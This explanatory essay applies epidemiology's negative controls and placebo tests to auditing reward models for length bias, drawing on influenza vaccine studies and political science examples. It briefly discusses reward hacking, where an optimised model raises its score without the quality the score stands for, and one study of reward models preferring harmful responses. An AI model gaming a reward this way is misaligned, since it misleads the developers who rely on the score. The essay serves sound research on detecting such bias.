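# Negative controls as tests of reward models trained on human preferences

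## Reward models, response length and negative controls

A reward model is a statistical model, trained on human comparisons, that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers of language models use the score in place of human judgement because people cannot grade every response that a model produces during training. But the score can rise with features, such as length, that merely happened to accompany the responses people preferred. Epidemiologists have a related problem when they use medical records to learn whether a vaccine works, because people who choose to have the vaccine differ from people who do not. One of their tools is the negative control, an analysis in which the true effect should be zero, so any effect that appears is a sign of bias.

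### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training sequence, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In Lambert's account, preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. There are no correct answers to check scores for these qualities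 against, so a faulty score is hard to notice.

Reward models are trained on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt x, two responses y and y′, and a preference label recording which response a rater chose. Lambert gives an example of how much two acceptable responses can differ. For a question about sleeping better, one response is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark room. The other has headings and numbered steps, recommends morning light, and adds a note on seeing a clinician if the trouble persists. In its simplest form, the label doesn't include the rater's reason for choosing one over the other.

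To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. In the notation of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, it comes to this:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

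The function r is a neural network, usually a language model with a small final layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts its parameters to minimise

loss = − Σ log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response the rater chose, y_l is the other one, and the sum runs over all the comparisons. A pair in which the chosen response leads by 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss. If the chosen response trails by 2, the pair adds about 2.13, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the model gets wrong.

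*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences enter the formula, adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no prediction, and a raw score of 3.2 has no meaning on its own. The work therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons outside the training data, by its calibration (whether its probabilities match how often people choose each response) and by downstream behaviour. For the same reason, "no effect" in an audit has to mean a reward difference of zero between two responses to the same prompt.

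Developers also use the score outside reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, the developer also trains the language model on the responses kept. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, also mention data filtering and automated red-teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make a model behave badly. All these procedures select for a high score, whatever produced it. If the score overrates some feature, the selected responses will tend to have more of it. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score goes up but the quality it stands for does not.

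### Length as a spurious feature and as a real one

Length is the most familiar example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites reports, from the first applications of RLHF to language models up to the present, that scores correlate with length independently of content quality. It attributes the correlation partly to preference datasets, in which longer responses are overrepresented among those that raters chose.

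To see how a reward model would pick this up, suppose that the longer response wins 60 per cent of comparisons and that the model's only information is which response is longer. The loss is then smallest when the model scores the longer response higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This result is the same whether raters preferred length itself or wanted the response to mention the morning light and the clinician, which takes more words.

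In the first case length is a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the reward should measure. In the second case it is closer to a by-product of quality, and sometimes it is part of quality itself. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which should be greater in a summary than in a piece of creative writing. No single rule relating length to reward would be right for both tasks.

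There is some evidence that removing length from the score makes reward models less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports work by Bu and colleagues (2025) on two remedies, one that balances the lengths in the training data and one that separates length from the rest of the score inside the model. Both weakened the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy at predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that length is pure noise. They are not decisive, however, because accuracy was again measured against human preferences, and annotators biased towards long answers would produce the same results.

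Fein and colleagues therefore want length to make no difference to a reward model's score only when the correctness of the answer stays the same. On this understanding, length bias is a reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher than shorter ones of the same quality. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines the term more widely, to include a preference for shorter responses. The wider definition has some justification, because Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise verbosity.

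A test for length bias has to compare responses of the same quality. Fein and colleagues worked with school mathematics, where one can confirm that a short and a long solution are both correct. Equal quality is harder to confirm for advice about sleep, and a plain correlation between length and score cannot show whether a reward model favours length itself or the content of the extra words.

### Confounding and the influenza vaccine

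Epidemiologists call a similar difficulty confounding. A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, so the two are correlated even if the treatment has no effect. For example, a vaccine that is only water might be given to 1,000 people, of whom 100 are frail, while 300 of 1,000 unvaccinated people are frail. If frail people have a 10 per cent chance of dying over the winter and everybody else has a 1 per cent chance, about 19 of the vaccinated people and 37 of the unvaccinated will die. The water appears to cut mortality by about half. Researchers who knew who was frail could compare equally frail people, but medical records may describe frailty badly or not at all.

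Influenza vaccination in older people is the standard real example. Many observational studies had reported that vaccinated people over 65 were much less likely to die during the influenza season. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people before, during and after the season, using data on 72,527 people aged 65 and over across eight years. The table gives the risk for vaccinated people relative to unvaccinated people, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

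| Period | Death from any cause | Hospitalisation for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before influenza season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During influenza season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After influenza season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Before the season began, when there was almost nothing for the vaccine to protect against, vaccinated people had 39 per cent of the risk of death of unvaccinated people. A real protective effect should be strongest during the season, but the gap was widest before it and narrowed from then on. This pattern fits the explanation that the people who got vaccinated were relatively healthy. Adjusting for the diagnosis codes in people's medical records did not help, because it moved the estimates further from 1 in every period. The bias before the season was large enough to account for the whole association during it, so this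 comparison could not show whether the vaccine worked.

*Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* reports much the same pattern among about 140,000 older people in Manitoba. The vaccine again appeared more effective before flu season than during it, and the usual statistical adjustments again increased its apparent effectiveness.

A negative control can also suggest that little confounding remains after adjustment. Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen (2021), in *Spotlight influenza*, studied roughly a million Finns aged 65 to 100 in each of eight seasons. Their control was hospitalisation for acute respiratory infection between July and September, when influenza is rare. Before adjustment, vaccinated people had the higher risk, with hazard ratios (ratios of event rates) between 1.08 and 1.40. This confounding was in the opposite direction from that in the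 American study, because vaccinated people in Finland were generally frailer. After adjustment for age, sex, previous vaccination, nights in hospital and chronic illness, the ratios fell to between 1.00 and 1.08. With the same adjustments, vaccination reduced laboratory-confirmed influenza by 16 to 48 per cent, depending on the season. Baum and colleagues concluded that little or no confounding remained, although the confidence interval still excluded 1 in two of the seven off-seasons.

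### The two conditions

All these studies used a negative control outcome, which is one that the treatment cannot affect but that shares the sources of bias of the outcome of interest. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) takes the two conditions in this definition from a 2010 paper by Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen that popularised the term in epidemiology. The no-effect condition requires that the treatment has no true effect on the control outcome, directly or indirectly. The shared-bias condition requires that whatever biases the main analysis also biases the control analysis. Deaths before the influenza season seem to meet both conditions, since the vaccine cannot prevent influenza that has not arrived, while frailty can cause death in any month.

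If the no-effect condition fails, an association in the control analysis may be a real effect rather than a sign of bias. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, reports that Hak and colleagues raised this objection to the influenza studies. They suggested that some influenza circulates in the months around the season, so the vaccine might do some good then. Against this, the review cites an analysis by Wong and colleagues, who used an instrumental variable, a source of variation in vaccination that works roughly like random assignment. The off-season effects disappeared, which favours bias as the explanation.

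Hospitalisation for injury may be a less safe control than it looks, because an influenza vaccine could prevent some injuries by preventing influenza, even though it does not directly stop falls. *Relative Effectiveness of the MF59®‐Adjuvanted Influenza Vaccine* cites emerging evidence that older adults hospitalised with influenza may have a higher risk of injury. The researchers therefore added more remote conditions, including appendicitis, cataracts, haemorrhoids and nail disorders. However, frailty may have little to do with nail disorders, which would make them a weak test for confounding by frailty.

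A null result in the control analysis is reassuring about the main analysis only if the shared-bias condition holds. Baxter, Ray and Fireman (2010), in *Effect of influenza vaccination on hospitalizations*, found that vaccinated people over 50 had fewer hospitalisations for pneumonia and influenza even before the influenza season, presumably because of confounding. They found no significant association with hospitalisation for trauma. Trauma alone would have given them little reason to suspect a problem. Baum and colleagues note that a control from after the season may also understate the confounding, because some of the frail people have died by then. The American mortality figures, which rise from 0.39 before the season to 0.74 after it, are consistent with that.

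Researchers can argue for the shared-bias condition from what they know of the subject, but they cannot verify it, as Bots and colleagues stress. In a review of 184 papers with negative controls, which Bots and colleagues cite, only 4.3 per cent explained why the control should share the bias of the main analysis. Even with a good control, a null result may come from two biases that cancel out, or from a test with too little statistical power. Schuemie and colleagues have developed an alternative that does not require researchers to argue for shared bias for each control. They run dozens of negative controls, 37 and 67 in their original two applications, and use the spread of the results to estimate how large the errors of such studies usually are. This method still assumes that the collection as a whole represents the biases of the main analysis.

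A negative control can also replace the treatment rather than the outcome. The substitute, called a negative control exposure, cannot affect the outcome of interest but shares the real treatment's sources of bias. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* gives the example of fluoroquinolones, a class of antibiotics, and the risk of seizures. Doctors prescribe fluoroquinolones for respiratory infections, and the infection itself might cause seizures. Macrolides are antibiotics that treat the same infections but do not raise the risk of seizures. If seizures are nevertheless more common among people taking macrolides, the infection is the likely reason, and the result for fluoroquinolones is suspect too.

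### Treatment, outcome and confounder in a reward model

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose applying these terms to preference data by treating the prompt and the two responses as the treatment, the preference label as the outcome, and the labeler's circumstances as a possible confounder. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers more than other people do, so their expertise influences both the text and the label.

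This account describes how people produce labels, whereas a reward model under audit is a fixed function that returns a score for any text the auditor submits. Added length could be the treatment and the score the outcome, but the confounder is less obvious because the auditor writes the texts and there are no patients making choices. There is also no obvious counterpart to the months before the influenza season, because it is hard to find a change to a text that certainly should not affect its score.

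## What makes a placebo test informative, and what could serve as one for text

Political scientists and economists also use negative controls, which they usually call placebo tests. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023), in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, examined 110 of these tests from four leading political science journals and worked out when such a test is informative. In each test, the researcher repeats the main analysis but changes the outcome, the treatment or the population.

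One study that Eggers and colleagues discuss used all three. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) found that Ukrainian precincts with better reception of Russian television news gave more votes to pro-Russian parties in 2014, but the transmitters might have stood near places that already favoured Russia. Peisakhin and Rozenas therefore replaced the outcome with the share of Russian speakers in each precinct, which a news broadcast could hardly change. They also replaced the treatment with reception of Russian sports channels, which had no association with support for Russia. Finally, they repeated the analysis among people with satellite dishes, whose viewing should not depend on the terrestrial signal, and found no association between the news signal and support for Russia. These results made it more plausible that the news itself had influenced votes.

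### Effect, bias and error

Eggers and colleagues start from a simple decomposition:

estimate = true effect + bias + sampling error

Sampling error averages out over repeated samples, but bias does not. The placebo analysis has the same three parts with values of its own:

placebo estimate = placebo effect + placebo bias + placebo sampling error

This carries over to reward models. Suppose a developer compares two language models on 1,000 prompts, and the reward model scores the newer one's responses 0.5 higher on average. Part of the 0.5 is a real difference in quality. Another part may be bias, such as a bonus for longer responses, and the rest is sampling error from the choice of prompts. In a placebo analysis, the developer would compare responses of equal quality, so that only bias and sampling error could produce a difference.

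In this framework, the no-effect condition becomes the assumption of no average treatment effect. An edit may therefore improve some responses and harm others, as long as the changes average to zero.

The shared-bias condition consists of two assumptions. If the main analysis is unbiased, the placebo analysis must be unbiased too, and if the main analysis is biased, the placebo analysis must also be biased, though not necessarily by the same amount. A placebo analysis with a bias of its own violates the first assumption and will raise false alarms about sound designs, while one that lacks the main analysis's bias violates the second and will miss flawed designs. Similar assumptions apply to standard errors, which must be reliable in the placebo analysis if they are reliable in the main one.

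*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment in reward models, includes a control with a bias of its own. The control data were 1,000 pairs in which the politer response was preferred. But the politer responses were 29 per cent longer and contained 37 per cent more hedging words, and 41 per cent of them had an exclamation mark, while none of the others did. After training on these pairs, the reward model's preferences on a separate evaluation set had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the difference in hedging, compared with 0.07 for the original model. The control model still preferred the harmful response in 9.5 per cent of cases. The paper suggests that hedging may be the reason, since the harmful responses in the evaluation set contained more hedges on average.

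### How far one result should change the odds

A placebo test is informative only if it is more likely to fail when the design is flawed than when the design is sound. Eggers and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule. Let p₀ be the probability that the test fails although the design is sound (the false-alarm rate), and p₁ the probability that it fails when the design is flawed (the power). If x out of n tests fail, then

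odds after = odds before × [p₀ˣ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ˣ] / [p₁ˣ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ˣ]

where the odds are those of a sound design against a flawed one.

With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a power of 60 per cent, a single pass multiplies the odds that the design is sound by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while a single failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.60, or 1/12. Starting from even odds, the probability that the design is sound rises to 70 per cent after a pass and falls to 8 per cent after a failure. A pass would multiply the odds by 12 only if the power were about 92 per cent.

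If the test's power is only 10 per cent, a pass multiplies the odds that the design is sound by 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, so the researcher learns almost nothing. Many researchers still present a pass as support for their design. Eggers and colleagues cite Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), who complain that researchers do this even when the test has very little power.

How to interpret a placebo test also depends on how likely bias was before the test. Eggers and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which a coin flip decides who receives the treatment. If the two groups differ, chance is still the best explanation, because it is practically impossible to weight a coin. A new reward model, by contrast, probably does have length bias, since researchers have reported it many times. If the odds that the model is free of this bias are 1 to 4, passing a test with 60 per cent power raises the probability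 that it is free of it from 20 to only 37 per cent.

The formula also applies to mixed results. With five tests at 60 per cent power each, one failure and four passes still raise the odds that the design is sound by a factor of about 2.7, while two failures and three passes lower them by a factor of about 11. This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent, given whether the design is sound. Tests that pad the same responses in five different ways would not be independent, so five passes would be weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

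In an audit of a reward model, false alarms may be a bigger problem than low statistical power. An auditor can easily score tens of thousands of pairs, enough to make even a tiny legitimate effect statistically significant. Suppose an edit ought to change the score by 0.02 and score differences have a standard deviation of 1. An unbiased reward model would fail a conventional significance test about 5 per cent of the time with 100 pairs, 52 per cent with 10,000 pairs and 98 per cent with 40,000. A biased model would nearly always fail with 40,000 pairs too, so a failure at that sample size would be little evidence of bias.

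### Why a failure may not mean confounding, and a pass may not mean its absence

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, argue that negative controls can lack both specificity and sensitivity. They lack specificity because an association in the control analysis can come not only from confounding but also from measurement error, missing data, or selecting cases based on a consequence of both variables. In an audit of a reward model, padding may raise the score because it happens to include a courteous phrase, not because it adds length. It may also push the end of the response past the model's input limit, changing the score for a purely technical reason.

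A placebo test can miss a bias when another bias cancels it out. If a reward model adds 0.3 for the extra length of padding and subtracts 0.3 for its repetitiveness, the padded response will get the same score as the original. Long responses that people or language models write in earnest are usually less repetitive, so they would still get the bonus for length without the full penalty for repetition.

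Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out that, even without cancellation, a finite sample cannot prove that the control association is exactly zero. A very precise estimate doesn't solve this, because a small bias in the control analysis may go with a large one in the main analysis. For example, 20 words of padding might raise a score by only 0.05. If the effect grows in proportion to length, two real responses that differ by 300 words would differ in score by 0.75 because of length alone. A clear bias in the control analysis can also go with a negligible one in the main analysis. A researcher therefore needs some idea of the relative size of the two biases before deciding what counts as a small result.

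Negative controls are also bad at detecting biases that move estimates towards zero. Bots and colleagues note that misclassified data can cause such biases, and suggest that positive controls may work better for them. In the extreme case, a reward model that gave every response the same score would pass every placebo test.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares an instrument whose output never changes to a thermometer stuck at one reading. The study asked seven language models instructed to grade text (LLM judges) whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, using some edits that altered the correct verdict and others that did not. With thresholds set to keep at least 90 per cent of verdicts the same under harmless edits, the judges kept 94.5 per cent the same, but they changed only 31.9 per cent of the verdicts that should have changed. Chen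 and colleagues also prove that neither rate places any limit on the other. They tested judges rather than reward models, but the proof applies to any procedure that turns text into a verdict. This is a strong reason to include a positive control in every audit, such as replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

A positive control also provides a scale. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a proposed check on studies of violent video games. Participants complete word stems such as "KI__", and the researcher counts the aggressive words. One group plays no game but is told to use as many aggressive words as possible. If a game seems to have a larger effect than this instruction, the result is suspect. Reward scores have no natural unit, so a similar comparison would help. An increase of 0.3 from padding is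 hard to interpret alone, but it would be worrying if correcting a wrong answer raised the score by only 0.2.

### Choosing controls in advance

Bots and colleagues recommend that researchers first name the bias they are looking for and the direction in which they expect it to act. They can then look for controls that meet both conditions. An exact match is rare, so researchers should decide beforehand whether a control must share every confounder or only the most important ones. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, 43.5 per cent of which did not specify the type of bias that the control was meant to address.

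In drug research, the assumption that a negative control has no effect needs its own evidence. Under the criteria Bots and colleagues describe, a drug counts as a negative control only if, among other things, its label does not list the outcome as an adverse reaction and large studies have found no association. The nearest equivalent for text is to ask people whether an edit matters. Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide whether each edit changed the correct verdict, and required an agreement of at least 0.75. They also used three separate families of language models to write, verify and judge the edits. Using the same model for all three tasks would have tested it against its own judgments.

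Researchers should also specify in advance what they will count as a null result. For a reward model this could be an average difference in reward of less than 0.1, which under the Bradley–Terry formula moves the predicted preference from 50 to 52.5 per cent at most. Hartman and Hidalgo recommend equivalence testing, in which a researcher assumes there is a bias until the data rule out one larger than the chosen margin. This would help with false alarms from very large samples. Eggers and colleagues consider this approach reasonable but add that researchers learn little from an imprecise test, whichever hypothesis they start from.

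Deciding early also matters because people who test their own designs usually want them to pass. A developer who tried ten kinds of padding could report only the three that left the score unchanged. Eggers and colleagues recommend preregistration, and they advise keeping the placebo analysis as close as possible to the main one, partly because this leaves less room for convenient choices. Bots and colleagues mention that if there are several controls, they can be ranked beforehand by how well each is likely to meet the assumptions. Averaging the results is risky because a control at +0.3 and another at −0.3 would average to zero, which would look like no bias.

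Preregistering a placebo test does not guarantee that its true effect is zero. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, trained a simple preference model on four surface features of citations, such as their number and format. In the main test, this model favoured a post-trained language model's responses over those of its base version in 85.8 per cent of pairs. The preregistered placebo compared two successive stages of post-training, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. The preference model should have favoured neither, but it favoured the later stage in 64.7 per cent of pairs.

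However, the average number of citations had risen from 0.76 to 1.33 between the two stages, so the preference model might have been responding to a real difference. Naboulsi then looked only at pairs with the same number of citations, a comparison not in the original plan. The placebo preference fell to 50.35 per cent, with a confidence interval from 49.2 to 51.5. Naboulsi concluded that the preference model had no directional bias of its own.

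The same restriction reduced the main preference to 51.6 per cent, which suggests that the model mostly rewarded the number of citations. But 856 of these 904 pairs were ties, each counted as half a win, and the model favoured the post-trained response in 38 of the other 48. A figure close to 50 per cent can therefore result from many ties and hide a clear preference among the remaining pairs.

### Many controls and imperfect ones

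Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology*, set out the statistical model behind Schuemie's use of many controls. Each control i has a true bias θᵢ, and the researcher observes an estimate βᵢ that also includes sampling error with standard deviation τᵢ:

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

βᵢ ~ Normal(θᵢ, τᵢ²)

The researcher uses the controls to estimate the average bias μ and its spread σ. If the treatment of interest has no effect, its estimated effect should follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² + τ², where τ is the standard error of that estimate. A conventional test would use mean zero and variance τ².

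The difference can be large. Suppose that adding a worked example to an answer raises its reward by 0.5, with a standard error of 0.05. The conventional test puts this result ten standard errors from zero. But if 40 supposedly neutral edits had an average effect of 0.1 and a spread of 0.2, the calibrated distance is (0.5 − 0.1)/√(0.04 + 0.0025), or about 1.9. The corresponding p-value is just above 0.05, so the increase could plausibly be no more than the error this reward model makes on neutral edits.

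A dispute about shark attacks shows the value of this approach with real data. Achen and Bartels (2017) found that beach counties in New Jersey turned against President Woodrow Wilson in 1916 after a series of attacks (p = 0.01). Eggers and colleagues describe how Fowler and Hall (2018) repeated the analysis for 593 combinations of state and election year without shark attacks. Fowler and Hall found a significant difference between coastal and other counties in 27 per cent of cases, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. In 32 per cent of cases the difference was larger than the one in New Jersey. This makes the original result look unremarkable, although coastal and inland voters may have diverged more often in later decades than in Wilson's time.

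The controls still have to be representative. If the 40 edits were mostly extra spaces and synonym swaps, their effects would be small and similar, and almost any change in length would look significant by comparison. Bots and colleagues warn that calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones when the controls are unrepresentative. Calibration also makes real effects harder to detect.

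Other methods accept that the placebo may have some true effect. Rohde and Hazlett (2023), in *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*, ask the researcher to propose plausible ranges for two unknown quantities. One is the true effect of the placebo. The other is m, the bias in the main analysis divided by the bias in the placebo analysis. For an altered outcome, the corrected estimate is

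corrected effect = main estimate − m × (placebo estimate − true placebo effect)

They develop similar machinery for an altered treatment, with a somewhat different regression. The formula above illustrates the idea for a reward model, where the two estimates come from separate experiments. Suppose that adding an explanation to an answer raises its score by 0.8, and that padding of the same length raises it by 0.3. Readers might reasonably disagree about whether padding should leave the score unchanged or lower it by up to 0.1. If m is between 0.5 and 1.5, the corrected effect of the explanation is between 0.2 and 0.65. For the whole effect to be bias, m would have to be at least 2, so a critic would need to argue that the reward model's length bias is at least twice as strong for explanations as for padding.

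Subtracting the placebo estimate is the special case in which m is 1 and the true placebo effect is zero. *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance*, a 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that this doubles the variance, which is a large increase to accept if the placebo estimate is indistinguishable from zero. The post also objects to the common practice of ignoring a placebo result that is not significant. It recommends a partial adjustment, with the amount estimated from repeated experiments where these exist. Variance is a smaller concern in audits of reward models because more pairs will reduce it, though they won't show whether m is 1 or 2.

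### Candidates for text

Hunter and colleagues divide experimental controls by which quantity should be zero. It can be the outcome under one treatment, such as the change in blood pressure of a person who sits quietly. It can also be a contrast between two treatments, such as the difference between the short-term effects of caffeinated and decaffeinated coffee on body weight. Only contrasts suit reward models, because a single score has no meaning on its own. An auditor can construct a contrast by altering the treatment, the population or the outcome.

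A placebo edit alters the treatment by replacing a real improvement with a change that should leave the response's correct score the same, such as padding. Chen and colleagues stress that whether an edit is neutral depends on the criterion. A change of tone is neutral when judging whether a claim fits the evidence, but not when judging tone. The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it is neutral, since replacing "some" with "all" can make a true sentence false, while a complete rewrite may preserve its meaning. Most reward models learn from overall preferences without a single stated criterion, so almost anything a reader notices could legitimately matter, including the time it takes to read the padding.

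Padding can still be useful because the likely direction of its true effect is known. If padding never improves a response, a higher score must be due to bias or sampling error, and the bias is at least as large as the average increase. A lower score could be either a fair penalty for wasted words or a bias against length, which matters for the newer reward models that penalise verbosity. As for shared bias, padding should be a good test for length bias if it reads like ordinary text, but a poor one for a preference for headings or a confident tone.

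A neutral pair changes the population of comparisons. Its two responses differ in length or style, but neither should win. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem come close to this, but neutral pairs are harder to construct for advice or poems. The responses should also differ in length about as much as those in ordinary pairs do, or the bias will have little chance to appear. Careless matching can create a new problem. Chen and colleagues found that RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, tried to control for length by including only pairs in which the correct response was never longer than the other. As a result, the shorter response was correct in 59.7 per cent of pairs, and a reward model could score well by favouring short text.

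An auditor can also pair two real responses with a prompt that neither answers. Whatever made one response more helpful for the original prompt should then hardly matter, but any difference in length remains. The no-effect condition is fairly plausible here, although one of the irrelevant responses may still be better written or less offensive. Shared bias is harder to defend, because a reward model might give all irrelevant responses very low scores and add a bonus for length only when the response is on topic. Eggers and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the Ukrainian satellite viewers, who may have been richer and more mobile than other people and so subject to different confounding.

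Altering the outcome is harder, because an ordinary reward model produces only one, the score. A check against an answer key would be uninformative as a second outcome. It meets the no-effect condition, since padding a solution does not change its final answer, but the key has no length bias, so the check would give the same result however biased the reward model was. An answer key is better used to confirm that an edit or a pair is neutral.

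A second score from the same network would be a better candidate. Some reward models could score correctness and helpfulness separately, and padding that adds no claims should not affect correctness. If the correctness score rises anyway, the two scores may well share the same bias. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to language models that simulate users in experiments. They check whether a simulated user's fixed traits, such as race, change with the version of the AI agent it talks to. In a real experiment these traits could not change, so a shift suggests that the two versions are in effect being compared on different users. Lin and colleagues warn that traits only weakly related to the hidden differences between users will make the bias look smaller than it is. Similarly, a correctness score that depended on little besides a few key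 facts might stay constant while the helpfulness score rose with length.

The remaining candidate is raters' verdicts on an anchor pair, a fixed pair of responses that they all judge. These verdicts can serve as a control outcome for the labels the raters give elsewhere. A rater's preference for long responses, for example, will probably affect both. Epidemiologists often rely on time or distance to guarantee the no-effect condition. Shi and colleagues cite studies of sigmoidoscopy, a bowel examination, that used deaths from tumours beyond the instrument's reach as a control outcome. For raters, task order could guarantee the no-effect condition, because responses they see after judging the anchor pair cannot influence that verdict.

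Shi and colleagues also require that a negative control outcome not be too rare. An anchor pair on which 98 per cent of raters agree would reveal little about differences in taste. It would work better as a positive control, like the questions with known answers that survey researchers use to find inattentive participants.

| Candidate | Part altered | No-effect condition | Shared-bias condition |
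|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo edit, such as padding | Treatment | Doubtful, since padding may deserve a lower score | Good for length if the padding reads like ordinary text, poor for other features |
| Neutral pair | Population | Good for two correct solutions, doubtful for advice or creative writing | Good if the responses differ as much as ordinary pairs do |
| Mismatched prompt | Population | Fairly good, since neither response answers the prompt | Uncertain, since the bias may depend on relevance |
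| Answer-key check | Outcome | Good if the final answer stays the same | Poor, since the key has no length bias |
| Separate correctness score | Outcome | Good if the edit adds no claims | Plausible, since both scores come from one network |
| Rater's verdict on an anchor pair | Outcome | Good if the rater judges the anchor pair first | Good for raters' tastes, poor for errors that arise in training the reward model |

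Most published "placebo" tests of reward models alter the treatment, so they don't use negative control outcomes. They resemble the comparison of two antibiotics more than the count of deaths before the influenza season. An auditor who alters the treatment has to choose which feature to vary, and can only find a bias that someone already suspects. A test that alters the outcome keeps the original treatment, so it could also reveal a source of bias that nobody had thought of, provided that the source affects both outcomes.

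## Where preference labels resemble a confounded study, and where they do not

A control outcome reveals a bias only if it shares the source of that bias, so an auditor needs some idea of why a reward model favours length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar take the texts as the treatment and the label as the outcome, and ask when one can infer from recorded labels what people would choose if somebody else had decided which texts they saw.

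### Raters who write their own prompts

In this causal model, L(x; y, y′) is the label a rater would give on seeing prompt x with responses y and y′. It is 1 if the rater would choose y and 0 if the rater would choose y′. Every rater has such a potential label for every combination of texts, but a dataset contains labels only for the combinations each rater saw, so the reward model has to predict the rest.

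Three assumptions would justify these predictions. Consistency means that the recorded label is the rater's potential label for the texts on the screen. It could fail if, for example, the choice also depended on the previous comparison. Unconfoundedness means that raters' potential labels are independent of which texts they happen to see. Positivity means that every combination of texts has some chance of appearing. Together they give

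E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

The left side is the share of all raters who would choose y. The right side is the share who did choose it among the raters who saw these texts.

Positivity cannot realistically hold for the texts themselves, because any dataset can contain only a tiny fraction of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that choices depend on a limited number of features, such as correctness and style, and that every combination of these features can occur.

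Unconfoundedness, in their words, is "about who scores the texts and not their contents". It holds if researchers assign prompts to raters at random, but it can fail if raters write their own prompts, as users of a chatbot do. Invented numbers can illustrate their example of medical experts. Suppose half the raters are experts. Whatever the topic, experts choose the more detailed answer 80 per cent of the time, and other raters choose it 40 per cent of the time. If experts write 90 per cent of the medical questions and 10 per cent of the everyday ones, the detailed answer will win 76 per cent of the medical comparisons and 44 per cent of the everyday ones. With randomly assigned prompts, it would win 60 per cent of both. A reward model trained on the users' own prompts would learn that medical questions call for detail and everyday questions do not, although no rater's taste depends on the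 topic.

The 76 per cent figure is still the right prediction as long as experts ask most of the medical questions, but it becomes misleading when patients start to ask them.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of such sorting using HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) had added synthetic labels for each set based on the other objective. These labels allowed Kobalczyk and van der Schaar to vary ρ, the share of training examples in which the type of prompt matches the rater's objective. Prompt type and objective are unrelated at ρ = 0.5 and always match at ρ = 1. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons.

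The experiment compared three reward models that all received the rater's objective. The base model took the objective as an extra input. The multihead model extracted one set of features from the text and had a separate scoring layer for each objective. The adversarial model added a penalty for features that let a second network predict the objective. The table gives each model's accuracy on new comparisons, in per cent.

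| ρ in training | Base, mismatched prompts | Multihead, mismatched prompts | Adversarial, mismatched prompts | Adversarial, matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 66.3 |
| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 68.4 |

Accuracy on mismatched prompts fell towards the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, while accuracy on matched prompts rose slightly. A developer who tested the model only on data collected in the same way as the training data would have seen an improvement. The adversarial method helped at intermediate values of ρ but not at ρ = 1, where the training data contained no mismatched examples.

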